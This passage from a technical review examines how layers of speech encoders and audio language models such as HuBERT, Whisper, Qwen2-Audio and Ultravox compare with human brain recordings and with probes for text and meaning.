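Millet and colleagues found the highest scores in primary auditory cortex, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. The results differ mainly because the studies used different baselines. Millet and colleagues tested whether a trained network predicts brain activity better than an untrained one, while Li and colleagues tested whether it does better than a detailed description of the sound. A layer can predict an area's activity very well and still add nothing to what a spectrogram already predicts.

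Most of a network's score in the superior temporal gyrus and sulcus doesn't depend on anything it has learned about speech. In these areas, wav2vec 2.0 with random weights reached 67% of the score of the network trained on the listener's language, and a network trained on sounds other than speech reached 87%. Averaged over the brain, training on the listener's own language instead of a foreign one raised the correlation by only 0.002, though this effect was statistically very reliable because there were so many participants.

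In 2022, Vaidya and colleagues looked more closely at what the layers shared with the brain, using only six participants but more than five hours of stories. Of the four self-supervised models they tested, HuBERT predicted brain activity best, and its ninth layer was best both across the cortex and within auditory cortex. Huo and Dunbar found that word identity peaks at the same layer.

To map which layers best predicted which brain areas, Vaidya and colleagues subtracted each voxel's average score and each layer's average score. Lower layers then did relatively better in primary auditory cortex, and upper-middle layers did relatively better in the angular gyrus. Before this subtraction, the upper-middle layers predicted most of the cortex best, and in primary auditory cortex the lower layers matched but did not beat them.

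They also used variance partitioning, which separates what two sets of features explain jointly from what each explains alone. They fitted one regression with feature set $A$, one with $B$ and one with both, and computed

$$r^2_{\mathrm{shared}} = r^2_A + r^2_B - r^2_{A \cup B}, \qquad r^2_{A\ \mathrm{only}} = r^2_{A \cup B} - r^2_B$$

Suppose a HuBERT layer explains 9% of a voxel's activity, a set of word vectors explains 8%, and the two together explain 11%. Then they share 6 percentage points, with 3 unique to the layer and 2 unique to the word vectors.

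In the actual data, layer 1 explained very little that standard acoustic features didn't, and it missed activity that articulatory features, which describe how speakers produce phonemes, could predict. Layer 9 covered nearly everything that the acoustic and articulatory features explained, and it overlapped with the word vectors much more than layer 1 did. In high-level areas, word vectors still explained some activity that layer 9 did not. Layer 9's overlap with the word vectors may not reflect meaning, because word vectors also identify words, so a layer that only recognises words by their sound could produce the same overlap.

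*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the order holds for audio networks in general. It compared 19 networks, trained for tasks from speech recognition to music classification, with brain scans of 28 people who heard 165 short everyday sounds. Most of the networks predicted the brain responses better than a standard acoustic model of auditory cortex. Middle stages generally fitted primary auditory cortex best, and deep stages the surrounding areas.

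However, some state-of-the-art networks predicted brain responses much worse than others, so good performance on an audio task doesn't guarantee a match. Networks trained to recognise speech in background noise did better than those trained on clean speech, and networks trained on several tasks at once did best. Because many of the networks were not speech encoders and many of the sounds were not speech, the order of layers probably reflects how sound networks in general build up complex features, rather than anything specific to language.

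### Whisper and a hundred hours of conversation

All of these studies used prepared recordings, but Goldstein, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space captures the neural basis*, recorded four epilepsy patients around the clock as they talked with family, friends and hospital staff. The recordings include about 50 hours of listening and 50 hours of speaking, around 520,000 words in all. They analyzed data from 644 electrodes in the left hemisphere.

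For every word, Goldstein and colleagues took three sets of hidden states, or embeddings, from a small version of Whisper with four encoder layers and four decoder layers. The acoustic embeddings came from the encoder's input, before any Transformer layer. The speech embeddings came from the encoder's top layer, and the language embeddings came from the decoder's third layer. They reduced each set to 50 dimensions, then fitted a separate ordinary regression, without the ridge penalty, for each electrode at 161 time offsets, from two seconds before each word began to two seconds after.

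While the patients were listening, the acoustic embeddings significantly predicted activity at 46 electrodes, the speech embeddings at 186 and the language embeddings at 135. The speech embeddings predicted activity better in the superior temporal gyrus and in areas that control movement, while the language embeddings did better in the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus. Correlations reached 0.5 at the best electrodes, which is high for unscripted conversation.

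For their main analysis, Goldstein and colleagues took language embeddings from Whisper's decoder. They had disconnected it from the encoder and given it a written transcript, which human transcribers had helped to produce. The decoder therefore worked as a text model, and GPT-2, which processes only text, gave similar results. The match with language areas shows that a network given the right words predicts activity there well, but not that meaning emerges at some depth as Whisper processes audio. This limits how far the result applies to assistants such as Qwen2-Audio, which use Whisper's encoder without its decoder.

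When the decoder received the recording as well as the transcript, its hidden states predicted brain activity better, even in the inferior frontal gyrus. So activity in this language area reflects more about an utterance than its written words.

The timing broadly fit the standard pathway. During listening, the speech embeddings best predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus 54 milliseconds after a word began, on average, and the language embeddings best predicted activity in the inferior frontal gyrus at 247 milliseconds. During speaking, the order reversed: prediction peaked in the inferior frontal gyrus about half a second before the word and in the movement areas about 200 milliseconds before it. The gap of roughly 190 milliseconds during listening doesn't cleanly measure travel time between areas, because the two peaks come from different embeddings as well as different areas,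 and because Goldstein and colleagues averaged the brain signal over 200-millisecond windows.

In the Google Research article *Deciphering language processing in the human brain through LLM representations*, Schain and Goldstein (2025) call the overall pattern a "soft hierarchy" because both kinds of embedding predicted activity in both kinds of area to some extent. They also point out that a Transformer processes hundreds or thousands of words at once, while the brain's language areas seem to process them one after another.

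### Following Whisper's layers through time

Later work has examined the layers inside Whisper's encoder, which Goldstein and colleagues mostly left aside. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (Ciferri, Boccato and colleagues, 2026) used ECoG recordings of nine people listening to a 30-minute podcast. It replaced the usual linear regression with a small recurrent network that learns which moments of sound to use when predicting each moment of brain activity.

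The fourth of the encoder's six layers gave the best predictions overall. Early layers did best before and around the start of a word, and middle layers afterwards. The most predictable sites shifted from the back of auditory cortex towards the frontal lobe and the front of the temporal lobe.

The recurrent network predicted brain activity clearly better than ridge regression on the same hidden states, with an average correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.23 in one belt of auditory cortex next to the primary area. But as with a deep probe, a higher score from a more flexible model is weaker evidence about the layer itself. The network could also use sound from up to two seconds after the start of a word to predict earlier brain activity, so its timing shows which moments correlate, not how quickly the brain processes the word.

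*Deep-learning models reveal how context and listener attention shape electrophysiological correlates* (Anderson, Davis and colleagues, 2024) used the same size of Whisper encoder but found a different best layer. It predicted electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and is as fast as ECoG but much less precise about location. In 19 people listening to an audiobook, prediction accuracy rose with depth and was highest at the sixth and last layer. The two studies differ in recording method, regression and speech material, so it isn't clear which difference explains the different best layers.

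Anderson and colleagues also controlled for acoustics by analysing brain recordings from people who heard two audiobooks at once and paid attention to only one. Deeper layers predicted the brain's response to the attended book better than early layers did, but they had no such advantage for the ignored one. Both voices reached the ears, so the advantage must depend on how the brain processed the speech. It could still reflect recognition of words and word parts, as Anderson and colleagues interpret it, more than understanding of the story.

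### Cortex works partly in parallel

Each layer of a speech encoder receives its input from the layer before, so information can reach layer 10 only through layer 9. In the brain, signals can bypass stages. Li and colleagues point to earlier anatomical work showing that the superior temporal gyrus also receives signals directly from the thalamus, and to evidence that it doesn't depend entirely on primary auditory cortex. This would help explain why primary auditory cortex didn't behave like a stage between the midbrain and the superior temporal gyrus.

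Primary auditory cortex may also be too varied to match a single layer. In *Functional characterization of human Heschl's gyrus in response to natural speech*, Khalighinejad, Patel and colleagues (2021) recorded inside Heschl's gyrus in eight patients. Tuning to sound frequency decreased and information about phonemes increased from the back, inner end of the gyrus to the front, outer end. If different parts of the gyrus match different layers, averaging over its electrodes, as Li and colleagues did, could make every layer seem to match equally well.

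Hullett and colleagues extend the case for parallel processing to the frontal lobe. They recorded from 17 patients who had electrodes over both the temporal and frontal lobes. Some sites in three frontal areas responded to speech at the same time as the fastest sites in the superior temporal gyrus, or slightly earlier, often within 80 milliseconds. On the standard account, the frontal lobe should respond only after the superior temporal gyrus.

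The early frontal responses also carried the same kind of information as the early temporal lobe responses. For sites that responded within 200 milliseconds, Hullett and colleagues fitted a model that predicts activity from the pattern of sound frequencies over time. The frequencies and rates of change that sites responded to most strongly did not differ significantly between the two lobes. At these early sites, the sound model predicted activity better than a model based on word meanings, while at later sites the two models did about equally well. Brain scans showed likely nerve fibre connections from the thalamus and primary auditory cortex to the frontal lobe.

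This evidence doesn't rule out a hierarchy. Fewer frontal sites responded to speech, and their responses were weaker. The areas had similar timing only among responses that began within about 200 to 240 milliseconds, and they differed when Hullett and colleagues included slower responses. These results would fit well with a frontal lobe that receives both a direct early signal and a later processed one.

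The parallel routes are also not fully independent. *Causal evidence from invasive recordings reveals distributed acoustic feature encoding* describes a patient who could no longer tell voices from other sounds when researchers electrically stimulated either Heschl's gyrus or the back of the superior temporal gyrus, so both areas seem to have been necessary for the task. But this was a single patient who had already lost much of the temporal lobe, and telling voices from other sounds is far simpler than understanding speech.

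Parallel processing makes it riskier to infer what a layer contains from which brain region it predicts. A layer might predict activity in the inferior frontal gyrus because it represents words in context, or because some neurons there respond to the same acoustic patterns as auditory cortex. ECoG can separate these cases to some extent, because the acoustic responses come earlier. In fMRI, responses at 80 and 400 milliseconds end up in the same two-second image.

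## Does a match with the brain show that a layer holds meaning?

An encoding model can show that a layer of HuBERT predicts activity in a language area, but not whether the prediction relies on the meaning of the words or on sounds that vary along with the meaning. The most direct test so far suggests that it relies on the sounds. When researchers subtracted phonological features from wav2vec 2.0, it lost nearly all its fit to language areas, while text models kept most of theirs. Researchers later trained speech encoders on brain recordings and concluded that this made the encoders more semantic, but most of their tests don't separate meaning from sound.

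### Subtracting the sounds

*Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (Oota, Çelik and colleagues, 2023) used fMRI recordings of six people who listened to a set of stories and also read them. For reading, the words appeared on a screen one at a time, each for as long as it had lasted in the audio. The study compared two speech models, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, with the text models BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5.

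To subtract a feature, the researchers predicted the hidden states from it. Let each row of $H$ be a layer's hidden state for one brain image, and let the matching row of $L$ describe the sound at that time. They computed

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \lVert H - L\theta \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2, \qquad R = H - L\hat{\theta}$$

Here $L\hat{\theta}$ is the part of the hidden states that a linear model can predict from the sounds, and $R$ is the remainder. They then fitted the usual encoding model to $R$ instead of $H$ and compared the two scores. If a layer predicts a voxel with a correlation of 0.30 and its remainder predicts it with a correlation of only 0.03, the sounds account for 90% of the fit. $R$ may still contain traces of the sounds in nonlinear form, but the encoding model is also linear, so these traces could add little to its score.

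Of all the features tested, a phonological set mattered most to the speech models. It has 108 numbers for each image: 18 descriptors, such as how vowel-like the speech is, each summarised by six statistics, such as the mean and the maximum. Removing this set cut wav2vec 2.0's fit during listening by 80 to 100% in late language regions, which include the angular gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus. The fit fell across the network's layers, not only on average. Text models lost only about 10%. Giving the speech models up to 64 seconds of context instead of two didn't change the result.

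In early auditory cortex, by contrast, the speech models kept a significant part of their fit after the subtraction, while the text models' fit came almost entirely from simple counts, such as the number of letters. Speech encoders therefore share something with auditory cortex that standard acoustic features don't capture.

The reading sessions show that a raw score can be misleading. The speech models received only audio, yet when people read in silence, the models predicted activity in the early visual cortex better than in the language regions. Letter counts explained much of this fit, because longer words have more letters on the screen and more phonemes in the recording. Taken at face value, the score would suggest that a speech encoder represents what printed words look like.

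The subtraction probably removes some meaning along with the sounds. The phonological features correlate at 0.62 to 0.70 with other low-level features, such as the numbers of letters, phonemes and words, and a heated argument in a story differs from a slow description in content as well as tempo. But the same subtraction only slightly reduced how well the text models predicted brain activity, so language areas must have much activity that the sounds don't explain, and the speech models failed to predict it. This agrees with the word-pair tests, in which speech encoders placed similar-sounding words closer together than synonyms.

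### Training speech encoders on brain recordings

If speech encoders lack what language areas represent, they might learn it directly from brain recordings. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, tried this with 12-layer versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's encoder. They averaged each encoder's output over time and added a linear layer to predict fMRI activity at 30,000 to 50,000 voxels. They then trained both the new layer and the Transformer layers to reduce the prediction error. They tuned a separate model for each participant on 24 stories and tested it on a held-out story.

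Tuning on brain recordings raised the fit to late language regions by about 30% in wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but not significantly in Whisper. After tuning, subtracting low-level features removed less of the fit in all three encoders than it had before. Tuning on shuffled brain recordings lowered the fit, so the gain depends on pairing the recordings with the correct speech.

This looks like a direct reply to Oota and colleagues, but Moussa and colleagues used a milder test. They removed the power spectrum, pairs and triples of phones, and articulation, but not the phonological set, whose removal had most reduced wav2vec 2.0's match with the brain. Nobody knows whether a brain-tuned encoder would pass the harder test.

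Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, repeated the tuning for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and examined each layer separately. Before tuning, the upper-middle layers predicted late language regions best, and the last layers did about as well as the early ones. After tuning, the fit mostly rose with depth and was highest in the late layers. They also trained four linear probes on every layer:

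| Probe | Best layers before tuning | Best layers after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral features | Early and middle | Early and middle |
| Which of 35 spoken commands the clip contains | Little change | Little change |
| Which of 39 phonemes occur in the clip | Upper-middle | Late |
| Phonetic type of sentence | Upper-middle | Late |

Moussa and Toneva count the last two as high-level tasks, but neither requires meaning. The sentence types come from a speech corpus with one set of sentences designed to bring out dialect, another to cover many combinations of phones, and a third that is more natural, so a probe could sort them by sound. Performance on word recognition, which comes closer to meaning, barely changed.

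The move to the late layers may also be due more to where the training signal enters the network than to a resemblance to the brain. Tuning attaches the brain prediction to the top of the network, so the last layer has to carry whatever helps with it. Something similar happened when developers trained wav2vec 2.0 to transcribe speech, and its upper layers no longer went back to resembling the input.

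The 2024 study provides better evidence of meaning through a 2,000-word version of the word-pair test. In the late layers of the tuned encoders, the gap between synonyms and similar-sounding words narrowed, whereas in the original encoders it stayed the same or widened. The tuned encoders also did better at choosing which of 46 actions a spoken command calls for, though a model can do fairly well on such tests by spotting single words. Emotion recognition improved slightly in one encoder and got slightly worse in the other two.

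The results for Whisper are harder to interpret. Its original encoder often scored close to chance on these tasks, which is implausible for tasks about words, since Whisper transcribes words well. A one-second command fills a thirtieth of Whisper's 30-second input, so averaging over the whole input could have hidden the command. If so, part of Whisper's large improvement after tuning may come from output that loses less information when averaged.

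More brain data brought larger gains in fit. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) tuned each encoder on data from three participants together, with about 16 hours of speech per person. The fit to language regions rose by up to 50%. For people whose scans weren't used in the tuning, the tuned encoder matched the original's best score with only about a fifth of the usual data. Vaidya and colleagues found that tuning on fMRI also helps encoders predict ECoG, so the encoders aren't just learning quirks of fMRI's slow blood signal.

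### Does the improvement need a brain?

Tuning a speech model to match a text model may work nearly as well as tuning it to match the brain. In *BrainWavLM*, Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) tuned the first nine layers of a 12-layer WavLM so that the ninth layer's output would predict fMRI recordings of three people listening to stories, with about 18 to 20 hours of data per person. They also tuned the model using hidden states from the text model LLaMA, run on transcripts of the same stories, in place of the brain recordings. Tuning on the brain recordings improved the average fit across cortex by 12.5%, and tuning on LLaMA improved it by 11.1%.

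They then probed each layer for acoustic features and for GloVe vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of 300 numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. Both kinds of tuning made acoustic features harder to predict from the later layers and word vectors easier to predict, and by the ninth layer their word-vector scores were about equal. The rise is consistent with more meaning in the layer, but it could also reflect better word recognition, as could the overlap between HuBERT's ninth layer and word vectors.

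A control by Vattikonda and colleagues further weakens the semantic reading. They also tuned models on auditory cortex alone, which makes up only 1,300 to 2,700 of the more than 80,000 voxels. The fit to the rest of cortex still improved by 11%, compared with 13% after tuning on all of cortex. If tuning an encoder on an area that deals mainly with sound produces most of the improvement in predicting language areas, much of that improvement probably isn't about meaning.

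In the multi-participant study, tuning encoders on a text model's features also improved results on the phoneme and sentence-type tasks. Brain-tuned encoders eventually matched that improvement but did not clearly exceed it. A developer who wants an encoder to capture more word meaning can therefore get most of the benefit from transcripts and a text model, which cost far less than brain scans.

### Intrinsic dimension

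Studies repeatedly find that intermediate layers of text models, and upper-middle layers of many speech encoders, predict brain activity best. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) relates this to a layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which its hidden states vary. A mountain road curves through three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single number, the distance along it, locates any point on it. Similarly, hidden states made up of hundreds or thousands of numbers can lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions.

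Distances between neighbouring points reveal the number. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$. If $r_k$ is the distance from a hidden state to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, then

$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

If reaching twice as many neighbours means going 1.41 times as far, the dimension is about 2, and if it means going only 1.07 times as far, the dimension is about 10. Cheng and colleagues used an estimator that fits the full distribution of these ratios over many points. For speech encoders, they estimated the dimension from 10,000 audiobook clips instead of the stories used in the scanner, so the estimate describes the layer in general.

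In text models, intrinsic dimension tracked a layer's match with the brain much more closely than next-word prediction did. The comparison tested a rival explanation, that layers match the brain because both predict the next word. Prediction was measured by training a simple map from each layer to the vocabulary and recording its error on the next piece of text. This error kept falling up to the last layer, while the match with the brain peaked 40 to 70% of the way through. In five of the six text models, the rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and fMRI fit across layers was between 0.82 and 0.94.

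The speech encoders gave uneven results. In the table, a correlation near 1 in the intrinsic dimension column supports Cheng and colleagues' explanation, while a correlation near −1 in the next-word error column supports the rival explanation, because lower error means better prediction.

| Encoder and number of layers | Layer with highest intrinsic dimension | Best layer for fMRI | Best layer for ECoG | fMRI fit and intrinsic dimension | fMRI fit and next-word error |
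|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM base, 12 | 9 | 10 | 7 | −0.14 | 0.85 |
| WavLM large, 24 | 20 | 19 | 22 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Whisper large, 32 | 30 | 32 | 31 | 0.97 | −0.98 |

Only the results for the large WavLM clearly support intrinsic dimension as the explanation for the fMRI fit. In Whisper, next-word prediction explains the fit just as well, and anything else that changes steadily with depth probably would too. In the small WavLM, intrinsic dimension peaks close to the best fMRI layer but predicts almost nothing about how the layers rank. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the small model's resemblance to auditory cortex at the level of sound. The figures are also less certain than their two decimal places suggest, because a table of robustness checks in the same paper gives 0.84 for Whisper at what it labels as the same setting.

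A high intrinsic dimension alone doesn't produce a match with the brain. As random features were given more dimensions, their correlation with fMRI levelled off at about 0.04, while the best model layers exceeded 0.1 with fewer dimensions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that both the dimension and the match result from rich, abstract features the models have learned.

Tuning experiments complicate that conclusion. When Cheng and colleagues tuned the small WavLM on brain recordings, its brain fit, word-vector scores and intrinsic dimension all rose. When they tuned it on a Llama text model instead, brain fit and word-vector scores rose but intrinsic dimension did not. A layer can therefore gain word meaning, as measured by these probes, without a rise in intrinsic dimension. It seems possible for intrinsic dimension to rise without a gain in word meaning too, since differences between voices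 or background noises also give hidden states more ways to vary. Intrinsic dimension can't show what a layer represents, but measuring it takes little compute, requires no labels and may help narrow a search.

### Brain evidence from complete assistants

Nearly all this work concerns speech encoders. According to *Do Models Hear Like Us?* (2026), few studies have systematically compared EEG recordings with audio language models that follow instructions.

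*Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (Oota, Pahwa and colleagues, 2025) included two such models, Kimi-Audio and a Qwen audio model, in a study of four people who watched films in a scanner. Each model received the soundtrack with one of five instructions, such as to caption the audio or identify the speaker. The audio models showed significant gains over the study's simpler baselines mainly in auditory cortex and the middle frontal gyrus, a language region. Across the whole brain, they did worse than some video models that had no instruction tuning. That comparison isn't quite fair because the participants also saw the film, while the audio models received only its sound.

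The instruction given to a model affected which brain areas it predicted best. Instructions to caption the audio or detect sounds best matched auditory cortex, while instructions to describe the audio in detail best matched higher areas, including the inferior frontal gyrus. However, the researchers averaged hidden states over the words the model generated, not over its audio positions. The results therefore describe a model writing an answer about the sound, and they can't show where the model turns incoming speech into meaning.

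The study's main layer maps come from a video model, Qwen2.5-VL. Early layers matched sensory areas and deep layers matched language areas, as the standard hierarchy predicts. When the prompt was a meaningless string of symbols, this gradient disappeared and early layers fitted best across most of the cortex. If audio language models behave the same way, how well a layer matches the brain will depend on the user's prompt as well as the layer's depth.

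### What a brain score adds to the choice of a monitoring layer

For an assistant with a Whisper encoder, the brain results agree with the probes. In the large encoder, the layers that best fit fMRI and ECoG recordings and the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension are all among the top three. Word identity and matches between translations are also strongest near the top. In WavLM and HuBERT, brain fit tends to be highest about three quarters of the way up or a little later. Those layers are a sensible place to start looking for abstract information because a second measure, which needs no labels, agrees with the probes.

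Even this use needs better controls than most studies apply. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, reanalysed three sets of brain recordings with text models and tested each result against several controls, including one that shifted the model's features in time and another that shuffled the layer labels. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat a simple baseline, but none beat all the controls. The shuffled layer labels were among the controls that most often scored highest, which weakens the case for using brain fit to tell layers apart. But only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation, so we can conclude little from the reanalysis about studies that found a strong fit.

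A match with a sensory area can be as misleading as a match with a language area. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) reports that the intermediate layers of the text model Llama 3.1 best predict activity in most of the cortex. But while people listen, the model's fit to primary auditory cortex tends to rise again in the last tenth of the network. Llama receives no sound, so this rise can't mean that its final layers process acoustics.

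Brain scores also provide no evidence that the assistant uses the information. Like any other linear probe, an encoding model can predict brain activity from directions that no later layer uses. Subtracting features doesn't solve this problem, because Oota and colleagues changed only the copy of the hidden states used in their regression and never ran the speech model on the altered states.

The closest thing to a test of whether models use the information that predicts brain activity comes from text models. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain activity badly while still modelling language. They did worse on linguistic tasks than control models that could still predict it well. So some of the information that predicts brain activity is probably useful to a text model, or at least hard to separate from information that is. But the experiment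 doesn't identify the layer where that information matters, and nobody has shown the same for an audio language model.

The brain scores in these studies are averages over minutes or hours of stories with no labels for dangerous intent, so they don't measure how well a layer detects harmful requests. A layer could fail to distinguish "Unlock the door but not the window" from "Unlock the window but not the door" with almost no drop in its average brain score, but a security monitor that relied on that layer would fail. A developer can test for this directly by recording such pairs in many voices and training a detector at several layers. If the detector works best at a layer with a mediocre brain score, the developer should use that layer.

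## At what depth does speech become text inside an audio language model?

A speech encoder gives the language model vectors rather than words. An assistant such as Qwen2-Audio then has to connect the sound of "bank" with what its language model learned about banks from writing. The depth where this happens depends on the design. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe can recover about half the letters as soon as the sound enters the language model. In Ultravox, text builds up slowly and is clearest at the last layer. In models trained on mixed speech and text, text is present through most of the middle layers. In Gemma 4 12B, the identity of words is clearest about a fifth of the way through the layers.

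These results depend on what counts as "text". A probe may recover letters from a hidden state that doesn't yet align with any entry in the model's vocabulary. There is good evidence that words can be read from the models' hidden states, but much less evidence that the models depend on those words.

### Does an audio language model behave like a cascade?

If an audio language model turns speech into text internally, it should answer much as a cascade does. Billa calls this the cascade equivalence hypothesis. It applies only to tasks where the acoustic surplus is close to zero, meaning that the transcript contains everything the answer requires.

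A fair test has to use the same language model on both sides. Otherwise, two systems might disagree because one reasons better, not because they process sound differently. Billa therefore paired the recogniser Whisper with the language model inside each assistant, such as Llama 3.1 8B for Ultravox, and compared the answers one question at a time. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

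$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

On a balanced test with two possible answers, two systems that agree on 87.5% of questions have a kappa of 0.75.

Ultravox and its matched cascade agreed with a kappa of 0.93 when sorting news stories by topic, 0.78 on commonsense questions and 0.75 when judging whether a film review was positive. For comparison, two cascades that differed only in the quality of their recognisers agreed at 0.93 to 0.98. Ultravox is therefore almost interchangeable with a cascade for topics, but not for the other two tasks. On the commonsense questions, kappa was only 0.65 when the cascade used a different language model from Ultravox.

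The two systems also made the same mistakes. When both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, against 33% by chance. But in 81% of these shared errors the transcription was correct, so the mistake came from Llama, the language model they share. Llama would make the same errors however it received the words, so these errors don't show that speech became text inside the audio model. Shared mishearings, such as "mountie" becoming "Amante", don't show this either, because both systems use a Whisper encoder.

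The audio language models and cascades also stopped being equivalent in noise. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, the stronger cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the audio language models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on the sentiment and commonsense tasks.

### Letters early, words late

Billa ran 1,000 recordings through Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox and read nine layers of the language model in each, using two methods. A linear probe assigned a character or a blank to every position, and its score is the share of characters it recovered. The logit lens decoded each hidden state into a piece of text, and its score is the share of those pieces that appear somewhere in the transcript.

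| Layer | Qwen2-Audio: characters (probe) | Qwen2-Audio: text (logit lens) | Ultravox: characters (probe) | Ultravox: text (logit lens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.000 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.001 |
| 16 | 0.51 | 0.013 | 0.07 | 0.012 |
| 24 | 0.43 | 0.135 | 0.11 | 0.149 |
| 31 | 0.29 | 0.218 | 0.20 | 0.342 |

For Qwen2-Audio, the probe works best in the first two thirds of the language model, while the logit lens works only in the last third. A developer who used only one method would miss the layers where the other works best. One possible explanation is that the early layers carry the spelling in a form the output step can't use, and that later layers convert it into the model's own vocabulary, after which the spelling fades.

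In Ultravox, both scores rise with depth. Its language model seems to do the transcription that Qwen2-Audio does in its encoder. This fits the two systems' training. Chu and colleagues treat the weights of both Qwen2-Audio's encoder and its language model as trainable, and much of the training data was transcription. The probe recovered only 26% of characters from the last layer of an ordinary Whisper encoder, so the extra training may have made characters easier to recover from Qwen2-Audio's encoder. Ultravox was trained to give the right replies, with no reward for producing vectors that resemble letters.

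Ultravox's low character scores may be partly due to the probe, which can output at most one character per position. "Which bank is closest?" has 21 letters and spaces, and Qwen2-Audio gives it 30 positions, which is enough. An assistant with one position for every 160 milliseconds would give it seven or eight, so the probe would miss most of the characters even if the states clearly encoded the words. If Ultravox's connector shortens the sequence that much, its scores can't be compared with Qwen2-Audio's. The rise from 0.03 to 0.20 within Ultravox would still be real, because the number of positions is the same at every layer.

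The logit lens scores also require careful interpretation. Billa decoded only the audio positions for Ultravox, but the Qwen2-Audio figures cover every position, including the written instruction. The score also doesn't account for order, so "the" counts as a match if it appears anywhere in the transcript. In addition, a language model's last layer normally predicts the next word. When a speaker in one recording mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", Ultravox's last layer gave "the House of Commons in July", which looks more like a plausible continuation than a recognition error.

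### Is the decoded text enough to answer with?

Billa tested this by using the logit lens to decode text from Ultravox's last layer, then giving that text and the same question to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B. If the decoded text contains the information Ultravox uses to answer, the copy should give the same answers.

| Task | Ultravox's accuracy | Accuracy from the decoded text | Agreement with Ultravox (kappa) |
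|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 86.7% | 88.1% | 0.94 |
| Sentiment | 84.2% | 51.3% | 0.14 |
| Commonsense questions | 66.9% | 33.1% | 0.25 |

The decoded text was as good as the audio for identifying news topics, although only about a third of it matched the transcript, because a word like "football" or "stocks" is enough to identify the topic. For sentiment, the decoded text did no better than chance, since losing a single "not" can reverse a review. Ultravox itself classified 84% of the reviews correctly, so it must have had information beyond the keywords that the logit lens recovered.

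### The erasure result is weaker than it looks

Readable text might still be a by-product that the model never uses. Billa tried to rule this out by using LEACE to erase text information from both models, then measuring their accuracy. Separate erasers targeted the first word of each recording, the characters at each position, and the number of times each character occurred. As a control, Billa removed random directions instead.

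| Model and what was erased | Dimensions removed | News topic (guessing: 25%) | Sentiment (guessing: 50%) | Commonsense (guessing: 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox, nothing | 0 | 82.9% | 86.1% | 70.4% |
| Ultravox, first word | 159 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ultravox, characters by position | 49 | 9.0% | 63.8% | 44.9% |
| Ultravox, character counts | 48 | 5.9% | 19.4% | 19.6% |
| Ultravox, random directions | 159 | 78.9% | 84.6% | 58.6% |
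| Qwen2-Audio, nothing | 0 | 80.6% | 83.0% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio, first word | 159 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio, characters by position | 49 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio, character counts | 48 | 20.1% | 35.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio, random directions | 159 | 74.0% | 79.5% | 51.0% |

An accuracy of 0.0% on 1,000 sentiment questions with two possible answers almost certainly means that the model stopped giving valid answers. A model that had lost only the words could still guess and get about half the questions right. To choose the wrong answer every time, it would have to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This weakens Billa's conclusion, drawn from the collapse to zero, that both models need their text representations.

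The procedure could easily have caused this. Billa applied the eraser at nine layers on every pass, including while the model was writing its reply, so the eraser also altered the states of the words being written. That might make a model produce gibberish even if it had understood the question. Billa also had to turn off LEACE's centring step, because the models collapsed with it on. The random control doesn't rule out this explanation. It removed the same number of directions, but random directions in a state of about 4,096 numbers probably matter less to the model than directions that vary with what people say, so removing them probably does less damage.

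Two results in the table are more useful because the model was evidently still answering. After removing characters by position, Ultravox scored 63.8% on sentiment and 44.9% on commonsense questions. Both scores are above guessing but well below the 84.6% and 58.6% it scored after removing random directions, even though the random control removed three times as many dimensions. So Ultravox probably depends somewhat on the directions that encode characters, though missing answers could again explain some of the lost accuracy. A better experiment would erase only at the audio positions, count invalid replies separately, and compare the probabilities the model gives to "positive" and "negative".

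A later experiment avoids the problem of invalid answers by measuring how well the model predicts text. In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, Billa (2026) looked for directions in which the connector's output varies a lot but ordinary text barely varies. In Qwen2-Audio, five such directions accounted for 97.6% of the variation, and removing them reduced the prediction error by 0.1%. Removing five directions in which text does vary, which held only 1.8% of the variation, raised the error by 1.0%. The effects are small, but they suggest that the language model relies on a small, text-like part of what it receives, although they don't show that this part consists of words.

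### Which language model is inside Qwen2-Audio?

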